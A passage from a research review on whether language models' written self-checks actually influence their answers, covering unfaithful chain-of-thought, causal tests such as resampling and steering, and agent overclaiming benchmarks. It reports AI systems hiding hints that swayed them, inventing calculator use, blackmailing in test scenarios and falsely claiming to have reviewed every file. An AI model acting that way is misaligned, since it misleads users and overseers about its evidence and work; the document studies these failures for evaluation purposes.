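| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% → 81.4% | 8% | 8% | 12% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% → 82.4% | 15% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% → 81.2% | 11% | 8% | 23% | 45% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% → 65.1% | 7% | 2% | 17% | 29% |
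| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% → 64.4% | 8% | 2% | 13% | 38% |

On MATH500, the models corrected a substantial share of their wrong first answers, between about 30% and 67%. On AIME 2025 they corrected at most 10%. The MATH500 figures may be somewhat too high, because the extractor sometimes mistook an intermediate value for a first answer, which would look like an error the model later corrected. The models gave so few wrong first answers on MATH500 that a handful of these mistakes would affect the figures. But the contrast with AIME is large, and it fits the earlier finding that models catch slips in work they can do and miss errors that reflect the limits of their ability.

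Kang and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer. This saved 30% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means about a quarter more wrong answers. On MATH500, the error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. A version that allowed more reflection on problems that seemed to need it saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. So the later text does contribute to the final answer. But stopping the model removes fresh attempts at the problem along with the checks, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

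### Training on text that contains checks

Reflections correct so few errors on hard problems that it is puzzling why models trained on long, reflective traces do so well. Kang and colleagues took correct traces from Qwen3-8B and made six versions, cut off after the first through sixth candidate answers. They then trained two ordinary models on each version, keeping the total number of tokens equal. Models trained on traces with six candidate answers scored about 4 points higher than those trained on traces with one. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later reflections for 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 2.65 and 1.15 points.

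They tentatively suggest that a trace with many reflections shows several ways to solve the same problem, so training on it makes a model better at solving new problems. Training on text full of checks raises accuracy, but mostly not by making the model better at checking.

Training on examples of successful correction didn't make models better at correcting their answers either. Kang and colleagues trained models on sets in which none, some or all of the problems had traces containing a corrected error. After a wrong candidate answer, the chance that the next one was right stayed between about 4% and 6%, with no upward trend. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect to training on reflective traces. In one 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the accuracy of the first answer by 7.7 points and the gain from reflection by 0.1.

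### Checks before the first answer

A model can also check its work before it reaches any answer, and Kang and colleagues' method doesn't count those checks. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used language models to divide traces into small steps and label how the steps relate. They found that three reasoning models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace and a final answer about 6 times.

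When one of these local checks led a model to contradict an earlier step, the replacement was right 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the original. This is a considerable improvement, but most of the steps the models overturned had been right. The replacements were also more likely than the originals to contribute to a correct final answer (20% against 5%).

The models' comments on their own work were also truth-sensitive to some degree. Steps with approving comments, such as "looks good", were correct 78% of the time, compared with 66% for steps with uncertain comments and 46% for steps with doubtful or rejecting ones. A reader who trusted every approved step would still accept an error in about one step out of five.

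Lee and colleagues inferred from the wording which steps depended on which earlier ones. They also measured how much each step affected the probabilities of later steps. This measure predicted the inferred links no better than the distance between steps in the text did. A step that reads as the reason for the next one may therefore have had little effect on it.

Long and colleagues also looked at checks in the middle of traces from four models, using GPT-5 as the judge. They report that 85–95% of rechecks confirmed earlier work, and that rechecks made up a larger share of reflection on easier problems. But at that rate, a trace with 20 rechecks would still contain one to three corrections, which could easily determine whether the final answer is right.

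Their remedy is a system that looks up similar past rechecks whenever a model starts one. If those rarely found an error, the system inserts a short text prompting the model to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy. The result shows that developers can predict which checks are dispensable, but not that a model could do without the rest.

### Corrections that don't correct

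In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) go further than Kang and colleagues and argue that a model's first solution is usually its best, so later ones do more harm than good. Later solutions corrected 5–8% of wrong first solutions on AIME 2025 and 1–4% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. These figures are consistent with the low recovery rates on hard problems.

The claim that continuing does harm is less secure. Jiang and colleagues report that solutions went from right to wrong in up to 21.2% of cases, but they excluded cases in which both solutions were right, so this isn't the share of right solutions that were followed by wrong ones. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, they also count almost three times as many changes from right to wrong as from wrong to right, whereas Kang and colleagues found that the same model's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 70.8% after its first answer.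 The results may differ because a trace can contain a wrong later solution and still end with the first one. Kang and colleagues' comparison uses the answer that the user receives, so it is the better guide to whether continuing helps.

Jiang and colleagues tested how a model responds to a flagged error by inserting a prompt into Qwen3-8B's traces that pointed out a mistake the model had made early on. The model properly corrected the mistake 67% of the time when it was still working on its first solution, but only about 5% of the time during later solutions. In 64% of those later cases it made what they call a fake correction, changing the wording but continuing to reason from the same mistake, and in 31% it refused to correct anything. In the fake corrections, the trace acknowledged a correct verdict that had no influence on the reasoning that followed.

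Changing strategy partway through a trace doesn't guarantee improvement either. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched more than a million traces, mostly from small models, for places where the model abandoned one strategy for another, often after a word such as "wait". They found these shifts in about 6% of traces. On mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was right in 14% of the traces with a shift and 33% of those without. Models may change strategy because an attempt is already going badly, so this gap doesn't prove that shifting does harm. But a gap of about 8 points remained after controls for the problem and for how randomly the model picked its words.

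They then asked the same model to reconsider and think step by step, and its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. They take this as evidence that the changes weren't random, because the model corrected 50,574 answers and spoiled only 23,500. However, the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones, and it corrected 23% of the wrong answers and spoiled 23% of the right ones. At those rates, reconsidering raises accuracy only if the initial accuracy is below about 51%.

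### Influences that the trace leaves out

A faithful trace reports what produced the answer. Researchers usually test for this by planting an influence and checking whether the trace mentions it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, using cues such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an answer attributed to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

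Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong option, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion or a tag that looked like an answer key. Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to that option, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify whether the trace acknowledged the hint.

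Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models were least likely to mention a hint about their own supposed earlier answer (35.5%) and most likely to mention information from unauthorised access to an answer key (79.4%). DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Grading the same traces with a different method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, so these percentages depend on the grading method as well as the model.

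A rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A user who sees only the answer may therefore learn nothing about an influence that the trace describes.

Traces can be unfaithful without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, reasoning that the two are in different hemispheres. When asked the reverse, it often answered no again, but argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

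Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model repeatedly gave the same answer to both questions and also leaned towards that answer on similar questions. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. They suspect that a bias towards yes or no comes first and the model then writes reasons to fit it. They acknowledge that the wording of a question might instead affect which facts the model recalls. However, they could partly predict the bias from the model's internal activity before the reasoning began, which supports their view.

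*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases in which the trace contains no false explanation but omits important parts of the decision, so a reader couldn't have predicted what the model would do.

### An omitted cause and an idle check

None of these experiments directly tests whether a check in the trace affected the answer. Suppose a user asks for Adam Kalai's birthday and adds that a friend thinks it is 3 July. The model adopts that date as its draft without mentioning the friend in its trace. It then consults a register, finds a date in the autumn and changes its answer. The check affected the answer even though the trace omits where the draft came from.

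In another case, the model writes that it is relying on the friend, adds "let me double-check", and then writes "yes, 3 July". It would have given that date whatever the check had found, but its trace would still pass a hint experiment because it acknowledges the hint.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms. A trace can be necessary, meaning that changing it changes the answer, and still omit information from the prompt that mattered. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) gives evidence that traces can strongly affect answers. Three models included an expected item in more than 99% of their answers. After researchers inserted a hint against that item into the trace, the two Qwen models included it less than 15% of the time.

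Hint experiments give some evidence of how well checks protect users. All of Young's hints pointed to wrong options, and models followed them 10,276 times. In those cases, any checks in the reasoning trace failed to prevent the wrong answer.

### When the answer depends on the trace

Boppana and colleagues tried to find out when a model settles on its answer. They trained a probe to predict the final answer from the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at each point in the trace. They also made the models answer early, and had another language model judge whether the text so far indicated a final answer.

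On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the probe could usually identify the answer from the start, long before the text revealed it. For example, DeepSeek-R1 had more than 90% of its probability on one option when it began a question about the term "New World Order". It still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times while its internal confidence stayed the same. On GPQA Diamond, which requires several steps of reasoning, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The difference between the two tests was very clear for DeepSeek-R1 and smaller for GPT-OSS-120B. Smaller models also settled on their MMLU answers later, presumably because they knew fewer of them outright.

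Later checks may still affect an answer that the probe can read early. Someone who is 95% sure of a sum can recheck it and change the answer if they find a mistake. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) notes that reasoning written after the conclusion isn't necessarily unfaithful. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer late in the trace, when it identified the question as being about Python 3, not Python 2.

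They also found that DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often per step in traces where the probe wasn't highly confident throughout, which suggests that its remarks about reconsidering partly reflect real uncertainty. But their abstract goes too far in saying that these remarks occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, because the highly confident traces contained them at nearly half the rate of the others. The remarks also didn't reliably coincide with a change in the model's internal confidence.

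*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links a trace's causal role to task difficulty, using errors planted in the trace. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) found more unfaithful traces on harder problems, which seems to suggest the opposite. In its sample, 23% of the traces with correct answers were unfaithful, compared with 52% of those with wrong answers.

The results are compatible if what matters is whether writing out the steps helps the model find the answer. Long multiplication and recalling an obscure birthday are both hard, but intermediate results help only with the multiplication, because reasoning can't supply a date the model never learned. *FaithCoT-Bench* fits this explanation, since unfaithful reasoning was more common on factual and specialist tasks than in logic and mathematics.

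Arcuschin and colleagues found the same problem when they raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. The model had declined to answer some questions with the smaller budget because it lacked the information, but with the larger one it wrote a longer trace and invented reasons for answering yes or no.

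## How to test whether a check influenced the answer

Counting the corrections that follow checks can't establish that the checks caused them. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected unusually good records of such corrections in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, a study of ten agents that do computing tasks by typing commands. To learn whether each agent's first complete solution was right before the agent checked it, the researchers rebuilt the files as they stood at that point and ran the official test on them. The agents then checked their solutions in 99.5% of cases. The checks detected 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49% of the errors they detected.

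Accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. The checks probably caused some of that gain, but an agent that kept working without checking might also have replaced a bad solution. To test whether a check influenced the answer, an experimenter has to change the check, hold everything else fixed and see whether the output changes. Researchers do this in several ways, from deleting the check to altering activity inside the network.

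### Deleting or corrupting the check

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning traces short after each sentence and had it answer immediately. They counted how often this answer matched the model's answer after the full trace. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

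How much the answers depended on the trace had little to do with how much the trace improved accuracy. Reasoning raised accuracy by only about one point on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, but AQuA was the only set where answers depended on the trace more. A passage of reasoning can therefore influence an answer without improving it.

Deleting a check can show that the passage affected the answer, but not whether the working, the verdict or the extra computation was responsible, because deletion removes all three. We also learn little from deleting a check that approved the draft, since the answer should stay the same without it.

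Corrupting the text keeps its length and form. Lanham and colleagues had another language model write a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there. In one problem, the altered sentence clearly affected the answer. The problem said that 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and the model had correctly worked out that 7.2% of the people own at least four. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its working, it got 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

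Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that many experiments of this type do not separate a model's dependence on late reasoning from its dependence on a stated final answer. Worked solutions to school mathematics problems usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24." When Garcia corrupted the last third of 300 such solutions, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, fell by 76 points. When Garcia removed the answer line first, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so most of the original drop came from the model's dependence on that line.

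Garcia also gave models correct working followed by a wrong answer line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line 63–100% of the time, Phi-4, with 14 billion, 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B about 1%. Checks often end by restating the answer, so the same thing could happen in a test of self-verification if an experimenter changes "so 1,440 is right" to "so 4,320 is right". A small model may just copy the new number. Garcia recommends first finding out whether the model can answer from the question alone, then noting where the text states the answer and corrupting every part of the text, including the beginning.

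In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrupted text that models wrote after they seemed to have settled on an answer. Replacing this text changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is no detectable effect. They also report that the model's internal answer never changed during such steps in 314 cases, but this is nearly true by definition because they had selected steps during which their internal signal hardly moved. That signal was the probability of the *correct* answer, so it can't show that a model has settled on a wrong one, which is when a check is most needed.

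### Replacing the check with filler

A check might help only because it gives the model more computation before it answers. Lanham and colleagues tested this on whole reasoning traces by replacing them with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest trace. Accuracy didn't rise, and on some datasets it fell slightly. Extra computation alone therefore didn't explain why reasoning helped that model. This may not hold for every model, since Garcia cites later research by Pfau and colleagues in which filler tokens did serve as hidden computation.

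To test whether a check influenced the answer, an experimenter can replace the check with filler of the same length and leave everything else unchanged. If the model corrects as many drafts with the filler, the words of the check contributed nothing. If it corrects fewer, something in the check mattered, but that could be a recalculated figure rather than the verdict on the draft.

### Flipping only the verdict

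Influence here means how much the answer changes when only the verdict changes. To test this directly, an experimenter changes "this is right" to "this is wrong", or the reverse, and leaves the question, the draft and the working unchanged. The model then continues, and the experimenter measures how often it keeps the draft. Jiang and colleagues came close to this test in one direction with Qwen3-8B. They inserted prompts pointing out real mistakes and found that the model mostly failed to correct them once it was past its first solution.

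The placement of the new verdict matters because the same words might work as an instruction if they appeared in the user's message. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* placed its hints inside the model's own trace, so the model continued from them as if it had written them.

A changed answer is more convincing evidence of influence when the experimenter can predict the new answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) ran such a test in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, though on reasoning steps in general and not on verdicts. They gave Qwen3-4B a list of invented facts, each linking one made-up name to another, and asked questions that required following two to six links. The model wrote down the name it reached at each step. The researchers then replaced one of these names with another. Following the remaining links from the new name led to a different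 answer, which the researchers knew in advance. The model gave that answer in 88% of cases. If the edit had only confused the model, it would rarely have given the predicted name.

If we flip a verdict to "passed", we can also predict the result, because the model should keep its draft. If we flip it to "flagged", we can predict that the model will drop its draft, but not what it will write instead. The model may also ignore a "flagged" verdict because it used the rest of the check. For example, if the working shows that 2 × 6 × 120 = 1,440 and the next line calls 1,440 wrong, the model may notice the contradiction and keep its answer.

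### Resampling from just before the check

An experimenter may insert a sentence that the model would never have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this matters in scenarios where models resort to blackmail, by inserting sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts into the models' traces. Handwritten sentences had effects close to zero on how often the models blackmailed. Sentences with the same meaning, selected from many samples the model itself had generated at that point, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

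The immediate effects differed less. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan after 65% of the handwritten insertions and 67% of the resampled ones. But the results are still a good reason to distrust a null result from a handwritten "this is wrong", because the model might have acted on the same verdict if it had been in its own words.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) describes the basic resampling procedure. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues restarted a model 100 times from just before a sentence and compared the final answers with those it gave when the sentence stayed in place. They counted only restarts in which the model wrote something that differed in meaning from the original sentence. In 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model working on hard mathematics problems, sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty affected the answer more than sentences that recalled facts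 or did calculations.

To test a check, the experimenter could sort the restarts by the verdict the model wrote. Every restart has the same question and draft, so only chance in sampling determines the verdict. This removes a problem with counting corrections in ordinary traces, where hard questions may produce both more flags and more errors. However, the restarts differ in more than the verdict, so a difference in the answers could also come from the working. And if the model passes a draft 100 times out of 100, there are no flagged cases to compare.

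Models also tend to restore what an experimenter deletes. If a model rewrites a deleted check later in the trace, the deletion will appear to have no effect. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until they had traces where the deleted content never returned, and measured the effect only in those. By this measure, sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" barely affected the decision to blackmail, although a reader could easily mistake them for the motive.

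*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that resampling takes a lot of compute. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. If each restart produces half a trace on average, 100 restarts from every sentence come to about 30 million tokens for a single trace.

Resampling can also measure how much of an outside influence passes through the trace. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong option, and selected traces that led to that option without mentioning the hint. They copied the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted option, so the trace carried the hint's effect without mentioning it. The hint also seems to have reduced checking, since the model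 wrote "wait" 30% less often when given a hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses causal mediation analysis to separate this indirect effect from any direct effect of the hint. Suppose a hint raises the chance of an answer from 20% to 60%, and the copied trace alone raises it to 50%. Then the trace accounts for 30 of the 40 percentage points.

### The True-Thinking Score

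In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025, revised 2026), Zhao, Sun and colleagues score every step in a trace by its effect on the answer. To score a step, they cut the trace right after it, add the words "The final result is" and record the probability the model assigns to *y*\*, its answer after the full trace.

They do this four times to cover each combination of the scored step intact or altered and the earlier steps intact or altered. To alter a step, they raise or lower its numbers by 1, 2 or 3. If the scored step has no numbers, they delete it.

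Two differences follow from the four probabilities. The first measures whether the step is necessary when everything before it is intact:

ATE_nec = P(*y*\* | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(*y*\* | earlier steps intact, step altered).

The other measures whether the step is sufficient to lead the model to *y*\* when the earlier steps contain errors:

ATE_suf = P(*y*\* | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(*y*\* | earlier steps altered, step altered).

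ATE stands for average treatment effect, a standard measure in causal statistics. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two differences:

TTS = ½(|ATE_nec| + |ATE_suf|).

Suppose a model has found that there are 1,440 ways to shelve some books, and then checks this twice. The table gives invented probabilities for the answer 1,440 after each check.

| | Earlier steps intact, check intact | Earlier steps intact, check altered | Earlier steps altered, check intact | Earlier steps altered, check altered | TTS |
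|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check 1 | 0.970 | 0.950 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.26 |
| Check 2 | 0.970 | 0.969 | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.002 |

Altering check 1 has little effect when the earlier steps are right (the necessity term is 0.02). But when the earlier steps contain errors, the intact check raises the probability of the right answer by 0.50, so the score is ½(0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26. Check 2 makes almost no difference in either case, so Zhao and colleagues would call it decorative.

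They scored eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. On the MATH benchmark, about 35% of the steps in Kimi-K2.6's traces scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those in Qwen3.6-35B's. Larger models generally had fewer such steps. Most low-scoring steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one example, Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then verified the result. Changing the numbers in the verification altered the model's confidence in cot *x* by less than one hundred-billionth.

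Pruning gives some independent support for the score. Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and had the model answer from the rest. It kept most of its accuracy, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 pruned traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its average trace shrank from 732 tokens to 488. The paper reports this as a 66% reduction, but these figures give one third.

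Deleting steps from a finished trace doesn't show that the model could have written the rest without them. If the model found an error during a check and redid the calculation, the new calculation stays in the trace after the check is deleted.

### What a low score can mean

A low score doesn't show that the model skipped a check or would have ignored a bad result. If the earlier steps are right and the model is already sure of its answer, a careful recheck that confirms the answer will have a necessity term near zero. The sufficiency term partly makes up for this, but only when the check contains enough information to recover the answer by itself, which "Yes, that's correct" does not. The score might barely move when Zhao and colleagues' procedure deletes that sentence. The score doesn't measure the effect of replacing the sentence with "No, that's wrong", which could have changed everything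 that followed.

Making the model answer immediately also tends to understate a check's influence, because a remark such as "wait, that's wrong" usually affects the answer through the work that follows, which the forced answer cuts off. When Bogdan and colleagues compared forced answers with resampling, calculations appeared to matter most under forced answers, while planning and doubt appeared to matter more under resampling. They point out that an early sentence in a trace can make a later, essential step inevitable, and that forcing an answer between the two would miss the early sentence's effect.

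If an altered step reads "2 × 6 × 120 = 1,442", the model may detect the error and disregard the step, which will then score as low as one the model never used. The score also omits the sign of each difference, so a check that misleads the model can score as high as one that corrects it.

The threshold of 0.005 is a choice, and it seems cautious for a single step because Zhao and colleagues found in their steering experiments that steps scoring below 0.03 were hardly distinguishable from steps scoring zero. But small effects can accumulate over a long trace, as they did in Macar and colleagues' experiment with hints. The 35% for Kimi-K2.6 is therefore safer to read as the share of steps with very little immediate effect than as the share of its reasoning that was for show.

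### Evidence from inside the model

An experimenter can also change the activity that the words produce in the network without changing the words themselves. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did this with their invented facts. They ran the model on an altered version of the problem, recorded the activity at a name it wrote, and copied that activity to the matching place in the original run. The answer changed to the predicted one in 77% of cases, compared with 11% when they copied the activity to a random place.

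Editing the text had changed the answer in 88% of cases, so they conclude that text editing overstates how much models depend on their written steps. That conclusion may be too strong, because part of the gap could come from limits of the patching method. Patching the relevant fact in the prompt, which the model needed in order to answer, changed the answer in only 83% of cases. The result for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, is more worrying. Patching its written steps changed the answer in 68% of cases with two links but only 30% with six, which suggests that the steps mattered less as the problems got harder. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) also reports cases in which the trace looked plausible but patching its internal activity had almost no more effect than control patches did.

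Zhao and colleagues used a method called steering, which changes a model's internal activity, to make models act on checks they had disregarded. They subtracted the average activity for zero-scoring steps from the average for very high-scoring ones, and added the difference to the activity at the step they wanted the model to use. They applied this to cases in which the trace contained a correct self-verification but the model followed errors planted earlier and answered wrongly. Steering at the most effective layer of the network corrected about 51% of these answers.

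This is good evidence that the checks contained usable information and that the model hadn't used it. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary traces, because the researchers planted the errors and selected the failures. Their controls also gave mixed results. In one test of making a model use a step, steering changed 55% of its answers, while a random change of the same size changed only 4%. In one test of making a model disregard a step, the figures were 91% and 77%, so most of that effect didn't depend on the direction they had found.

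In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) located a check more precisely. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a number game with problems such as making 28 from 20, 14 and 40. The model writes out successive attempts and marks each "this works" or "not 28", so the verdict always appears in a predictable place.

A simple probe of the model's internal activity just before the verdict could predict whether the model had found a solution, with more than 90% accuracy in most layers. Adding the probe's direction to that activity could make the model report success after failing, or failure after succeeding. Lee and colleagues then looked for the source of the signal among the model's 576 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier text. They found 33 that attended to the target number when the model reached a correct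 answer, and disabling as few as three of these stopped the model from verifying its solutions.

In this model, the verdict comes from comparing the result with the target. The researchers found similar components in a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. But the game's prompt includes the right result. This mechanism wouldn't help a model check someone's birthday, because the prompt wouldn't include the correct date.

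Circuit tracing maps which internal features contributed to an output. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to a recognisable concept. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku to compare three pieces of written arithmetic. In one, the model was asked for the square root of 0.64 and worked it out from the square root of 64, as its text implied. In another, it was asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, and it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The researchers found no sign of a calculation and called this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense.

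In the third case, the problem was to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had got 4 by hand. The model divided 4 by 5 internally and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. This was motivated reasoning, because the conclusion determined the step that was supposed to support it. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's working led to those instead, whereas on the square-root problem it always reached the right result. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 and division also moved the model away from 0.8.

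A request to check a user's sum could produce the same pattern. The trace would show a calculation that agrees with the user, but the model would have agreed with any sum. The three cases show that researchers can sometimes tell such a check from a real one, but not how common either is, because the researchers chose prompts whose mechanism they already had a good guess about. Their map of the network was also incomplete, so they couldn't rule out a calculation that it missed.

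### A worked protocol

An experimenter can combine these methods to test a model that writes checks in its trace. The experimenter starts with a few hundred questions that have known answers and that the model can't reliably answer from the question alone. Each question needs a true draft and a false one. The false draft should be a mistake the model has made on that question, or a planted error if it has made none. Using both drafts for each question reveals whether a check responds only to the topic, like the rule that flags every birthday.

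The model then checks every draft. Comparing how often it flags false drafts and true ones shows whether the check is truth-sensitive. To test whether the check influences the answer, the experimenter keeps 100 false drafts that the model flagged and 100 true drafts that it passed, and restarts the model from the end of each check. In some runs the check stays as written. In others, the experimenter flips the verdict, rewords it without changing its meaning, or replaces the whole check with filler of equal length. The verdict shouldn't state an answer that the model could copy, and its wording should come from the model's own samples where possible. The model then continues normally, with no forced answer.

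The table gives invented results for three models. Each figure is the share of drafts that the model revised or withheld.

| | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| False drafts, check as written | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False drafts, verdict reworded | 79% | 80% | 81% |
| False drafts, verdict flipped to "passed" | 20% | 77% | 79% |
| False drafts, check replaced with filler | 18% | 21% | 78% |
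| True drafts, check as written | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| True drafts, verdict flipped to "flagged" | 60% | 9% | 6% |

The three models behave identically when their checks are left as written. Model P's verdict clearly has influence, because flipping it changes what the model does in both directions, while rewording it doesn't. With 100 drafts in each condition, a difference of up to about 11 points could be chance, but flipping the verdict produced differences of 60 and 55 points.

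Model Q stops correcting most of its drafts when filler replaces the check, so the check influences its answers. Those answers don't depend on the sentence announcing the verdict, so the model probably uses something in the working, such as a recalculated total.

Model R corrects its false drafts regardless of what the check contains. This is strong evidence that the check didn't influence the answer, provided the model didn't check again after the restart. To rule that out, the experimenter has to search the continuations for new checks and flip their verdicts too.

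Some results would be less conclusive. If rewording the verdict changed the output as often as flipping it did, the model would just be unstable. If the model usually kept a correct draft that had been wrongly flagged, it might have noticed that the working contradicted the flag, so flipping the verdict to "passed" is the better test.

The test is easier to run when the check is a separate program or a separate request to the model, because the developer's software then holds the verdict and an experimenter can flip it without editing a trace. For agents, Luo and colleagues' method of rebuilding the files would let every condition start from the same state. Outsiders often can't run the test on commercial models because they can't edit the reasoning traces. They can compare the outputs with and without a request to verify, but they have to rely on the model's account of what happened in between.

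## Reports of checks that were never made

Outsiders may be able to find out whether a check took place even when they can't test whether it influenced the answer. When an agent opens a file, searches the web or runs a program, the surrounding software normally logs the command and its output. If the agent writes "I reviewed every file", anyone with the log can compare that statement with the files it opened, without knowing what the model believed or intended.

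An overclaim is a report of work that the record shows the agent didn't do. In an early case from April 2025, the research organisation Transluce investigated a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that claimed to have taken actions it never took. OpenAI later attributed o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

### A true answer with a false account

Suppose a user asks for Adam Kalai's birthday, and a model with web access gives the right date from memory. It adds, "I confirmed this in an official register", but the log contains no search. The date is accurate, but the user now has a false idea of the evidence for it. They may not look it up, and may trust the next date the model claims to have confirmed, which could be wrong.

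This answer would pass a test that grades only the date. An evaluator who also graded the sentence about the register would need the log to find that it is false. The false account is also worse than an unfaithful citation, where the model at least retrieved the page it cites.

### Counting the files an agent opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test of such reports. It has five tasks, each with between 100 and 519 files to review. Three involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of an infrastructure configuration, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. The other two are checking a collection of mathematical proofs and planning a software team's next few weeks from its backlog. For each task, the agent has to write a one-page brief and explain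 how it scoped its review.

The tasks are long but feasible. The prompts don't encourage the agent to cheat, and the tools work. Even the largest collection would fill only 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the eight proprietary models tested.

To measure coverage, a program finds the lines in each file that appear in no other file. It counts the file as touched if at least one of those lines appears in the output of a tool the agent used. Filenames don't count, because an agent can list a folder's contents without opening any files. A keyword search that returns one of those lines is enough, even if the agent never sees the rest of the file.

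Under this rule, an agent could see one line from each of 100 files and claim to have read them all in full, and the benchmark wouldn't count that as an overclaim. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent saw less than half of the lines.

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compares the agent's report with the list of touched files and classifies the report as a false claim of full review, an admission of partial review, or neither. This classification depends on the model's judgement, although the agent's actions are measured mechanically.

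### What the agents reported

Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models 20 times on each task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. It falsely claimed a full review in 409 of these incomplete runs, didn't disclose the gap in 213 and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues call the first two outcomes, which make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, misleading.

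In the table, the last three columns are percentages of each model's incomplete runs. The totals may differ by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Incomplete, % of all runs | Falsely claimed a full review | Left the gap undisclosed | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59 | 0 | 59 |
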